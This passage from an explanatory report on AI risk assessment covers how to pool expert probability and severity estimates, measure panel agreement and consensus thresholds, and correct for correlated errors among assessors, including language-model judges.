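The median is the middle value when the answers are in order, or halfway between the two middle values if *n* is even. The third common rule uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

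*o* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The organiser multiplies the assessors' odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result *G* back into a probability:

*G* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and the pooled probability = *G* / (1 + *G*)

Suppose that the five assessors of the chatbot keep their estimates of 1, 2, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The mean is 17.6 per cent and the median is 5 per cent. The odds are about 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is about 0.0835, which gives a probability of 7.7 per cent. If the maker has promised to act on any risk above 10 per cent, it has to act if it uses the mean of the estimates, but not if it uses the median or the geometric mean of the odds.

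The rules also react differently when one assessor takes a more extreme view:

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls from 1% to 0.01% | Highest answer rises from 60% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.6% | 17.4% | 24.6% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.7% | 3.2% | 12.2% |

The mean is clearly right if exactly one of the five assessors understands the situation and the organiser has no idea which. Each assessor then has a one in five chance of being that person, so the probability of the harm is the mean of their estimates. This fits a panel in which only the counsellor can see the harm fairly well. The mean keeps her warning visible, but it also lets her push the result over the 10 per cent level on her own, since any answer above 50 per cent will do so even if everyone else says zero.

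The median protects against this. Dalkey points out that it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. Rowe and Wright suggest using the median, or a mean that leaves out the extremes, when outlying answers might distort the result. One careless or dishonest assessor can hardly move the median, but neither can a well-informed one. The counsellor could raise her estimate from 60 to 95 per cent after seeing new cases, and the median would still be 5 per cent.

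The case for the geometric mean of odds is that evidence multiplies odds. Suppose that a new study triples the odds of the harm, and every assessor accepts it. Under this rule the pooled probability becomes 20 per cent whether the organiser combines the estimates before or after updating them. The arithmetic mean gives 39 per cent if the organiser combines first and 29 per cent if the organiser updates first. The rule's weakness is that it is very sensitive to answers near zero. If one assessor answers exactly zero, the pooled probability is zero whatever the others think, so the organiser has to forbid such answers or set a floor.

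All three rules work poorly when assessors hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two assessors both start at 5 per cent, and independent evidence moves each of them to 20 per cent. Someone with both pieces of evidence should estimate 54 per cent, but every rule above returns 20. Some forecasters correct for this by pushing the pooled probability further from 50 per cent, which they call extremising. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues found that an extremising formula outperformed several standard rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. Extremising is risky for estimates about AI because assessors who have read the same reports hold much the same evidence, and the correction would count that evidence several times.

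The mean seems the best of the three for deciding whether a rare but severe harm deserves investigation, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a missed warning may lead to far greater harm. The choice is less obvious for a published estimate, so the fairest course is to give the individual answers along with the pooled figure. Readers can then see that 5 per cent and 17.6 per cent come from the same panel.

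### Combining estimates of severity

Severity is harder to pool than probability because probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while severity has no such limit. Suppose that five assessors estimate how many people a leak of the chatbot's conversations would seriously hurt, and answer 100, 1,000, 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. The median is 1,000, the geometric mean is about 4,000 and the mean is about 202,000. Dalkey saw similar spreads in his experiments, where answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The first answers formed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that people guess a number's order of magnitude more than its exact value. This supports using the median or the geometric mean to describe what a panel typically believes. But if the assessor who answered 1,000,000 has good reason to expect that many victims, a planner who uses the median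 will be badly unprepared.

Many assessments rate severity in bands such as "minor", "serious" and "catastrophic" instead of numbers. An organiser can report the median band but shouldn't number the bands from 1 to 5 and average the numbers, because the step from 1 to 2 may double the harm while the step from 4 to 5 may multiply it by a hundred.

If the aim is to estimate expected harm, the organiser should also multiply each assessor's figures before averaging across assessors. Suppose one assessor expects 10 attempts a year to steal the chatbot's data, a 1 per cent chance of success each time and 10,000 victims per success, or 1,000 expected victims a year. Another expects 100 attempts, a 5 per cent chance and 200,000 victims, or a million a year. The average of the two is about 500,000. If the organiser averages the inputs first, the result is 55 × 0.03 × 105,000, or about 173,000. This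 is lower because averaging each input separately ignores that the same assessor gave the higher figure for all three.

### Cooke's classical model

So far every assessor has counted equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed instead to weight experts by how well they answer test questions. He described this method, called the classical model, in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The organiser mixes the real questions with ten or more test questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert who gives 10 as the 5th percentile, for example, thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below 10.

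These three figures divide the possible values into four bands. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into the bands in the proportions 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. The model measures the gap between these expected shares *p*ᵢ and the actual shares *s*ᵢ as

*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ × ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. For *N* test questions, the organiser calculates it by comparing 2 × *N* × *I* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, an expert whose bands contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers scores 1. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have 3, 7, 7 and 3 and score about 0.10. With 5 true answers in each band, the score falls to 0.00014.

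A second score, for information, measures how concentrated an expert's estimates are compared with a flat distribution over the whole range that the panel considers possible. Without it, an expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. If the first expert above has an information score of 1 and the second a score of 2, their weights are 1 and about 0.2, or 83 and 17 per cent of the total. The pooled result is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

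Performance weights can look better than they are when they are tested on the same questions used to set them. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008 and found no clear advantage over equal weights when he held questions back. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger check on 33 studies. They set the weights with 80 per cent of the test questions, scored the result on the rest, and repeated this for different splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. The gain came from narrower estimates, which were about twice as informative, while calibration on the held-back questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights. This is reasonable evidence for the model, though it covers only test questions, not the unknown quantities the studies were commissioned to estimate.

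Weights may also make little difference in practice. In a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues applied the classical model to the judgments of 22 experts. Lorenz and Fritz found that the performance-weighted median for 2050 under strong warming was close to the equal-weighted one.

Rowe and Wright doubt that an organiser can usually find good grounds for weighting experts unequally. A useful track record requires many similar past tasks, good results may have been luck, and with that much data a statistical model might do better than the experts. Hemming and Burgman are more optimistic in their guide to IDEA, because earlier performance on similar questions did identify the most valuable experts in a forecasting tournament. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether similar questions are available.

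Test questions are mostly a poor guide to how well assessors can foresee unprecedented harms from AI. The chatbot's maker could ask assessors how many users will delete the app within a month, or how the next model will score on a published test. A good answer would show that an assessor knows the industry and has a realistic sense of their own ignorance, but it would be little evidence that they can foresee what five years of daily conversation with a chatbot does to friendships. Such questions also favour people who work with statistics. An engineer would probably get a high weight, while a user's husband, who has never had to state a 95th percentile, might get none, even though he is the one who has seen the harm. Test questions could still help to weight engineers against each other on risks with comparable past events, such as a data leak.

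### Quantitative risk models for AI

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has made the most detailed attempt to build such estimates into a full assessment of AI risks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide a misuse scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these factors for attackers without AI, using historical data where possible. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI model of a given ability.

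To make "a given ability" concrete, the researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models. They ask each expert to suppose that a particular task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, and repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, with two rounds of estimates and a discussion in between. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study, gives the example of a ransomware model with ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, which requires 50 estimates from each expert, all with ranges and reasons. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, which is partly why the researchers also experiment with simulated experts.

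A computer then combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the resulting damage. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, for the reason shown by the two estimates of data theft above. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the final distribution is an equal-weighted mean of the experts' distributions. It can support statements such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that damage will exceed a billion dollars in a year", which a regulator can compare with a limit.

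Dividing a risk into steps makes each question easier to answer, but errors in the same direction multiply. If an attack has four steps, each with a true 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 6 per cent of the time. Experts who estimate 60 per cent for each step arrive at 13 per cent for the whole attack, more than double the true figure.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The ranges describe uncertainty about an average, not how much outcomes vary around it, so the model probably understates the total when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. It also leaves out some links between factors, such as more criminals trying an attack once it becomes easier. Most importantly for systemic risk, they don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up through knock-on effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The chatbot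 users' slow loss of friendships is a harm of this kind.

### When two panels answer the same questions

The pilot study for this method shows how much the estimates can depend on which experts take part. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, held a two-hour online workshop for specialists in cybersecurity and AI. They asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model, and told the experts that the probability without one was 25 per cent. They described five hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench and asked the experts to treat each in turn as the hardest the model could solve. They measured each puzzle's difficulty by the time the fastest human team had needed to solve it.

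Seven experts answered in two separate panels, which received the same material and included people from both the public and the private sector. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise. The average final estimates were as follows:

| Fastest human solution | Panel A | Panel B | Difference in points |
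|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 244 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| 330 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

The average difference is 16.6 percentage points, as Lorenz and Fritz also report. The panels nearly agreed about a weak model, for which everyone stayed close to the 25 per cent they had been given, but their estimates diverged as the imagined model became stronger. Panel A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them greatly. Panel B thought that puzzles are neat, isolated problems and that real malware development is messy, so a model that solves puzzles would add little to it.

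Discussion brought the estimates within each panel closer together, but it did not always reduce the difference between the panels. On the 244-minute puzzle, panel A's first estimates ranged from 40 to 60 per cent and its final ones from 55 to 60 per cent, while the difference between the panels' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. One member of panel B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. After that, even this expert's first estimates reflected the panel's view.

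The 16.6-point figure isn't a general margin of error for expert panels. The panels were tiny, and for the three hardest puzzles the published table has only three estimates from panel A and two from panel B. The researchers excluded answers from two experts who misunderstood the question, and other experts made different assumptions about the attackers' time and the victims' defences. Longer sessions and a more precise scenario would probably have reduced the difference.

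Even so, the study shows that the spread of answers within one panel is a poor guide to what another panel would say. For the hardest puzzle, both remaining members of panel B answered 38 per cent, while every member of panel A answered 70 per cent or more. A reader who saw only panel B's report would think the matter settled. Dalkey warned in 1969 that replacing many opinions with one is of little interest if equally competent groups come up with very different answers. In his experiments, larger groups agreed with each other more, but he had drawn those groups at random from the same pool of answers, and he doubted that anyone chooses real advisory groups that way.

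Pooling the two panels' estimates doesn't solve the problem. The average of all five estimates for the hardest puzzle is 58 per cent, which nobody believed, and it hides what the panels disagreed about. An organiser with 20 assessors would learn more by dividing them at random into four panels, keeping the panels apart until each has given its estimates, and publishing all four results. The panels could then exchange reasons. If they still disagree, as these two did about whether puzzles resemble real attacks, measuring is a better next step than voting again. Murray and colleagues suggest uplift studies, in which some people attempt a realistic task with the model's help and others attempt it without.

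## Measuring agreement and setting a consensus threshold

The two malware panels finished up to 34 percentage points apart, so they clearly disagreed. Most results are less clear-cut. Before announcing a consensus, an organiser has to decide what counts as agreement, how to measure it and how much is enough. A different decision on any of these can reverse the conclusion.

### Similar ratings, stable ratings and assent

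Organisers use "consensus" to mean similarity, stability or assent. Ratings are similar if the assessors' answers are close to each other, and stable if each assessor answers much as they did in the previous round. Assessors assent if they accept a shared statement, even if their ratings would differ.

Suppose half of the companion chatbot's assessors put the chance of widespread lost friendships at 2 per cent, half put it at 40 per cent, and nobody changes their estimate in the next round. Their ratings are stable but far apart. All of them could still agree that "the app may harm some users' friendships", because that statement is vague enough to fit both estimates.

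In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007) asked 12 healthcare students about teamwork over three rounds. Seven students agreed with one of the statements in each of the last two rounds, but agreement fell from 70 to 58 per cent because two students who had missed the second round disagreed in the third. The researchers also reworded some statements between rounds to bring the group closer to consensus, so students may have accepted a different claim from the one they first rejected. Group results can also hide individual changes. One statement ranked first for the group in every round, although many students moved it in their own rankings between the first two.

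Strong agreement is not always stable from one round to the next. In *Peri-operative pain management in major lower extremity amputation in vascular Surgery*, a British Delphi study, 32 statements reached strong agreement, but two of them lacked strong stability. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies and found that only 9 per cent used stability as a reason to stop, while 30 per cent stopped after a fixed number of rounds.

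### The common measures

The right measure depends on whether assessors sort risks into categories, rate them on a scale or rank them.

| Measure | Formula | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | matching answers / all answers | Categories or bands |
| Interquartile range | *Q*₃ − *Q*₁ | Ordered scales and numerical estimates |
| Cohen's kappa | *κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) | Two assessors sorting the same items into categories |
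| Krippendorff's alpha | *α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ | Two or more assessors, any type of scale, missing answers allowed |
| Kendall's W | *W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)) | Several assessors ranking the same items |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, from the lower quartile *Q*₁ to the upper quartile *Q*₃, so it ignores the extremes. If eight of ten assessors rate a risk 4 out of 5 and the other two rate it 1, the interquartile range is zero, as if everyone had agreed. *Omnichannel Strategy and Consumer Behavior in Distribution Channels* accepts an interquartile range of 1 or less on a four-point scale as consensus. This threshold is lenient because it would count a panel split evenly between 2 and 3 as agreeing, even when the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls between those two scores.

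Kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with *p*ₑ, the agreement expected if both assessors assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Alpha compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with *D*ₑ, the disagreement expected by chance. With alpha, the organiser can count "minor" against "catastrophic" as a larger disagreement than "minor" against "serious" on an ordered scale.

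*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* recommends alpha for data with gaps, assuming the gaps are completely random. Assessors on an AI risk panel often skip questions, but not always at random. A privacy lawyer might skip the questions about psychosis because she knows little about it, so the remaining answers may agree more than a full set would.

Kendall's *W* measures how closely *m* assessors agree when they rank *n* risks. The organiser adds up the ranks each risk received, then calculates *S*, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. *W* is 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)), and a value of 1 means identical rankings. Suppose three assessors rank four risks and the totals are 4, 6, 8 and 12. The average is 7.5, *S* is 35, and *W* is 12 × 35 / (9 × 60), or 0.78. A high value shows only that assessors agree on the order of the risks. They could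 all rank lost friendships first even if half of them thought that none of the risks mattered.

The make-up of a panel also affects these figures. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015) simulated three-round Delphi surveys and compared nine measures of consensus. Panel size affected the interquartile range most. Experts' readiness to conform to the group strongly affected seven of the nine measures, so a high score may partly reflect conformity.

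### Two assessors and 100 candidate risks

Suppose two assessors sort 100 candidate risks from a merged list into "systemic" and "not systemic".

| | B: systemic | B: not systemic |
|---|---|---|
| **A: systemic** | 2 | 4 |
| **A: not systemic** | 4 | 90 |

They agree on 92 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But each of them calls only 6 risks systemic, and two people who did that at random would already agree on most of the list:

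*p*ₑ = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.887

*κ* = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

Both assessors flagged 2 of the risks, and only one assessor flagged each of 8 others. If they had agreed that 46 risks were systemic and 46 were not, and each had alone flagged 4 of the remaining 8, agreement would still be 92 per cent but kappa would be 0.84.

Assessors can easily reach high agreement when most candidates are clearly not systemic, because every shared dismissal counts as a match. An assessor who dismissed all 100 risks without reading them would agree with A on 94, more than B did, but kappa would be zero. Rowe and colleagues had this problem when pairs of annotators checked their language model's work on the Reddit posts. In some samples, one annotator gave the same verdict every time, so kappa was zero despite high agreement.

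Similar figures occur in much larger datasets. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed at commercial recommendations. The classifications matched in 95.1 per cent of 7,763 cases. But because over 96 per cent of each company's failures fell into one category, chance alone would have produced 93.0 per cent agreement, and kappa was again 0.29.

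### Objections to kappa

Some statisticians regard a low kappa in such cases as a fault in the measure. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the objection that kappa is calculated as if assessors always guessed. Two good assessors may both dismiss 90 risks because all 90 should be dismissed, but kappa counts most of this agreement as chance. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which keeps kappa's formula but calculates chance agreement differently. With two categories, *p*ₑ becomes 2 × *π* × (1 − *π*), where *π* is the average share of items that the assessors put in one of them. For the 100 risks, *π* is 0.06, *p*ₑ is 0.113 and AC1 is 0.91.

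In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) recommend AC1 based on a case with 57 medical trials. Three evaluators classified each trial by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators agreed on 84 per cent of the trials, yet kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. But the low kappa was the better guide for anyone who needed to find the community trials. One evaluator found none, another found 4 and the third found 6, and the published figures imply that the last two had only one trial in common.

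*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports a more general defence of kappa by Kraemer and colleagues, who argue that high reliability is hard to achieve on any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke, who stress that AC1 does not repair kappa because it rests on a different model of chance. An organiser who switches to AC1 after seeing a low kappa is therefore measuring a different quantity.

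Kappa's instability is a more serious problem for lists of risks. If A and B had flagged four risks each, with none in common, they would still agree on 92 of the 100. But changed judgments on only two risks would have lowered kappa from 0.29 to −0.04. *Exposía* (2026), a paper on assessing academic writing, describes the same problem with alpha when graders rarely give a penalty.

A simple remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each category, which *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* favours for rare conditions. The organiser doubles the number of risks that both assessors put in a category, then divides by the total number of times the two assessors used that category. This gives 2 × 2 / (6 + 6), or 33 per cent, for "systemic" and 2 × 90 / (94 + 94), or 96 per cent, for "not systemic". These two percentages, with the table of counts, are more useful to the chatbot's maker than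 any single coefficient, because they show that the assessors mostly disagree about which risks are systemic, even though they agree about which are not.

### How published studies set their thresholds

*Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Although 98 of them claimed to assess consensus, only 72 defined it, and 64 did so in advance. The median threshold was 75 per cent. Researchers declared consensus in 86 studies, but they had set a threshold value beforehand in only 42 of these.

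Newer studies do not look clearly better. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, which covers publications from 2018 to 2021, thresholds ranged from 40 to 100 per cent, again with a median of 75 per cent. Only 36 per cent of the studies reported that the researchers had defined consensus in advance, and 61 per cent did not report when they had defined it. These figures probably make practice look better than it is, because the review excluded studies with no clear definition of consensus.

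The same percentage can also mean different things, because some researchers count only the assessors who chose one point on the scale, while others combine two or more neighbouring points. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Lange and colleagues that applied a 75 per cent threshold to scales of three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, but the number of points counted towards consensus also differed between the scales. Labels vary too, and agreement of 72 per cent is "high consensus" in one published grading scheme but only "majority agreement" in another.

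Telling panel members that they have nearly reached the consensus threshold could help them reach it. Schifano and Niederberger report that, in a study by Barrios and colleagues, participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion if the feedback showed more than 75 per cent agreement.

### One set of ratings under three rules

Suppose the chatbot's maker asks 40 assessors whether its current safeguards adequately protect users from losing their friends. Eighteen strongly agree, 15 agree, 2 are neutral and 5 strongly disagree. That is 82.5 per cent agreement. Three published rules, all applicable to a five-point scale, lead to different results:

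- *Entrustment in physician-patient communication* requires at least 80 per cent of answers in the top two points, a median of at least 4 and an interquartile range of at most 1. The ratings pass, with a median of 4 and a range of 1.
- *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and Content of Asthma Action Plan* requires more than 80 per cent agreement and less than 10 per cent strong disagreement. The ratings fail, because 12.5 per cent strongly disagree.
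- *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* requires 85 per cent agreement and sends statements between 70 and 85 per cent to another round. The ratings fail for now.

If the five who strongly disagree are the only relatives of users on the panel, the second rule is the safest of the three, because a limit on strong disagreement stops a large majority from outvoting the few people who have seen the harm. But a handful of assessors with a commercial interest could block a finding in the same way, which is a good reason to publish who disagreed and why.

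### Disagreement over facts and over values

Two assessors who disagree about a risk may expect different outcomes, or they may expect the same outcome but disagree about how serious it is. An engineer and a psychiatrist might both think that 5 per cent of an app's regular users will lose most contact with friends. The engineer calls this minor because the users chose the app, and the psychiatrist calls it serious because lonely people find it hard to stop using it. More data on friendships would not settle their disagreement, though it could settle one between assessors who expect 1 and 20 per cent.

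The organiser should therefore ask about facts and values in separate questions, such as how many users will lose contact, for how long, and how bad that would be. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* made a related distinction by having panel members state separately whether they agreed with a statement and whether the evidence for it was robust, and explain any disagreement. When the dispute is about facts, assessors can exchange evidence or propose a measurement. Discussion can also change people's values, for instance by bringing up a victim nobody had considered, but there is no reason to expect everyone to agree on values in the end.

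A consensus threshold is particularly misleading for value judgments. Suppose a panel has 30 engineers, who all rate a harm as minor, and 10 relatives of users, who all rate it as serious. The panel has a 75 per cent consensus on "minor", but with 10 engineers and 30 relatives the same consensus would be on "serious". Because the result depends entirely on whom the organiser invited, it would be more honest to publish each group's ratings and let the decision-maker defend the choice between them.

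### What to publish beside a consensus

Several guidelines now cover the reporting of Delphi studies. Under the CREDES checklist, reproduced in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, researchers should define consensus in advance where possible and plan what to do if the panel does not reach it. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* presents DELPHISTAR, a newer guideline that was itself developed through a Delphi study. The organisers invited 1,072 Delphi experts, of whom 91 completed the first round, and kept the items that at least 75 per cent of participants rated 6 or 7 out of 7.

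Published studies fall well short of the guidelines. Urbanelli, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, checked 86 studies on ear, nose and throat medicine. Only 22 explained how the researchers had handled dissent and unclear results, and 54 gave the number of experts in each round. None compared separate halves of the panel to see whether the result would repeat, a check that proved so useful in the malware study.

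A panel's report should give the full distribution of answers first, because the same percentage agreement can describe very different panels. If the five assessors who strongly disagreed about the safeguards had been neutral, agreement would still be 82.5 per cent. The report should put dissenters' reasons beside the numbers, in enough detail for readers to judge whether they rest on evidence, values or a misunderstanding of the question. It should also keep statements that did not reach consensus. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* keeps them as "areas of divergence".

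Dropouts can create a consensus even if nobody changes their mind. If 28 of the chatbot's 40 assessors agree with a statement, agreement is 70 per cent. If 8 of the 12 dissenters then leave, it rises to 28 out of 32, or 87.5 per cent. Among the studies Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, those whose panels did not grow had on average 19 per cent fewer experts in the last round than in the first. Researchers suspect that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave, but few studies investigate why their experts dropped out. The organiser can at least publish the earlier answers of everyone who left, and keep inviting them. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues, which Schifano and Niederberger cite, the response rate was 61 per cent when the organisers invited all the experts to every round and 46 per cent when they invited only those who had answered the previous round.

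## What agreement proves, and how shared errors weaken it

A panel can reach a wrong consensus even if it sets its threshold in advance, keeps its dissenters and publishes every answer. How strongly its agreement counts as evidence depends on how often the assessors are right and whether their errors are independent. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the eighteenth century, mostly as it applies to juries.

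### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. His theorem has two conditions. All the voters must have the same probability of being right, which must be above one half, and they must be right or wrong independently of each other. If both conditions hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100 per cent. (The theorem uses odd numbers of voters to avoid ties.)

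Suppose nine assessors vote on whether an entry on the companion chatbot's list is a real risk, and each of them is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if five or more of them are. The probability of exactly *j* correct votes is

C(9, *j*) × 0.7^*j* × 0.3^(9 − *j*)

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of nine. Added up for *j* from 5 to 9, this comes to 90 per cent. Three such assessors would reach 78 per cent and 25 would reach 98 per cent, so a large panel of moderately good assessors can do better than one very good one.

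The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than a single assessor when each assessor is more often wrong than right. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of nine is right 27 per cent of the time, and adding more such assessors lowers that figure further. This could easily happen with a risk that only a few assessors can see.

The question must also have a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether one in ten regular users will lose most contact with friends, but there may not be one to whether that loss would be "serious". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a long dispute over whether moral and political questions have correct answers.

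### From the vote to the probability that a risk is real

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability, before a panel votes, that the panel will be right. But the chatbot's maker already knows the vote and wants the probability that the risk is real. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule, but it needs three more numbers.

Assume 10 per cent of the entries on the list are real risks. Each assessor flags a real risk with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.2. Six of the nine assessors flag the entry about lost friendships.

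A flag is 3.5 times as likely if the risk is real as if it is false (0.7 / 0.2). The absence of a flag is 0.375 times as likely (0.3 / 0.8). If the assessors judge independently, these factors multiply:

3.5⁶ × 0.375³ ≈ 97

The odds before the vote were 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 97 gives odds of about 10.8, which is a probability of 91.5 per cent.

The result changes quickly with the number of flags:

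| Assessors who flag the risk | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 11% |
| 5 of 9 | 54% |
| 6 of 9 | 91.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 99% |

A majority rule gives the same result for five flags as for seven, although on these assumptions the probability that the risk is real is about 50% with five flags and nearly 100% with seven.

The other assumptions matter as much as the vote. If only 1 per cent of the entries are real, an entry flagged by six of nine assessors has a 49 per cent probability of being real. If 10 per cent are real but nervous assessors flag 40 per cent of the false ones, the probability is 29 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates for AI risks, so an organiser should treat 91.5 per cent as an illustration of how votes add up, not as the probability that a real panel's finding is correct.

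### The effective number of assessors

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the assessors err independently. This means that one assessor's answer wouldn't help someone who already knew the truth predict another's. Independent assessors can still agree, and good ones often do because they have all noticed the same truth.

Errors are correlated if assessors tend to be wrong about the same things. To measure this, an organiser needs questions with known answers. Suppose two assessors are each wrong on 30 questions out of 100. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 9 (0.3 × 0.3 × 100). If they are both wrong on 17, the correlation is

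(0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.38

The effective number of assessors is the number of fully independent assessors who would carry as much information as the actual panel. The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for people who live in the same area and so give similar answers. If *k* assessors are equally reliable and the mean correlation between their errors is *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* times the variance of one assessor's error. For *n* independent assessors it is 1 / *n* times. Setting the two equal gives

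*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With no correlation, *n* equals *k*. With perfect correlation, *n* is 1 however many people take part. In between, *n* can never exceed 1 / *r*:

| Size of panel | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

At a correlation of 0.4, expanding the panel from 9 people to 1,000 adds less than half an effective assessor. Keeping the panel at 9 but choosing people so that the correlation falls to 0.2 adds more than one.

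### Nine language models worth about two votes

The clearest measurement of this effect concerns language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

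The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes out of nine. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8 per cent. Kohli also simulated nine judges who had the same individual weaknesses as the models but voted independently, allowing for the difficulty of each pair. Their majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

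Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9.1 per cent. Independent judges would have had a rate of about 0.02 per cent.

Using models from different companies made little difference. The most similar pair of models, with a correlation of 0.60, came from Anthropic and Google. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number fell to 1.93. New wording and a different label order changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. The effective number was also between 2 and 2.5 on two other sets of sentences and on a task where the models chose the better of two responses.

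If the chatbot's nine assessors were as correlated as these models, their vote would be weaker evidence. One way to estimate how much weaker is to multiply the logarithm of the evidence by 2.18 / 9, which means raising the factor of 97 to the power 0.242. The factor drops to about 3, and the probability that the risk is real falls from 91.5 per cent to about 25 per cent. If all nine assessors flagged the risk, the probability would still be only 63 per cent.

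This discount is rough, because Kish's formula describes the noise in an average and may not describe the weight of a vote. Kohli's unanimous pairs allow a quick check. The models were right about 67.5 per cent of the time on average. If the three labels were equally common and errors were split evenly between the two wrong ones, 2.18 independent votes for the same label would be correct about 92 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 90.9 per cent. The match is encouraging, but it is one case, and the labels were not equally common.

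Kohli's findings about sentences may also not carry over to AI risks, because nobody can check whether a chatbot will erode its users' friendships by 2031 the way a reader can check whether one sentence contradicts another. Assessors of AI risks could be more correlated than Kohli's models, because they would rely on the same limited evidence. They could also be less correlated, because a psychiatrist and a user's husband have less in common than two language models do. Kohli's models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

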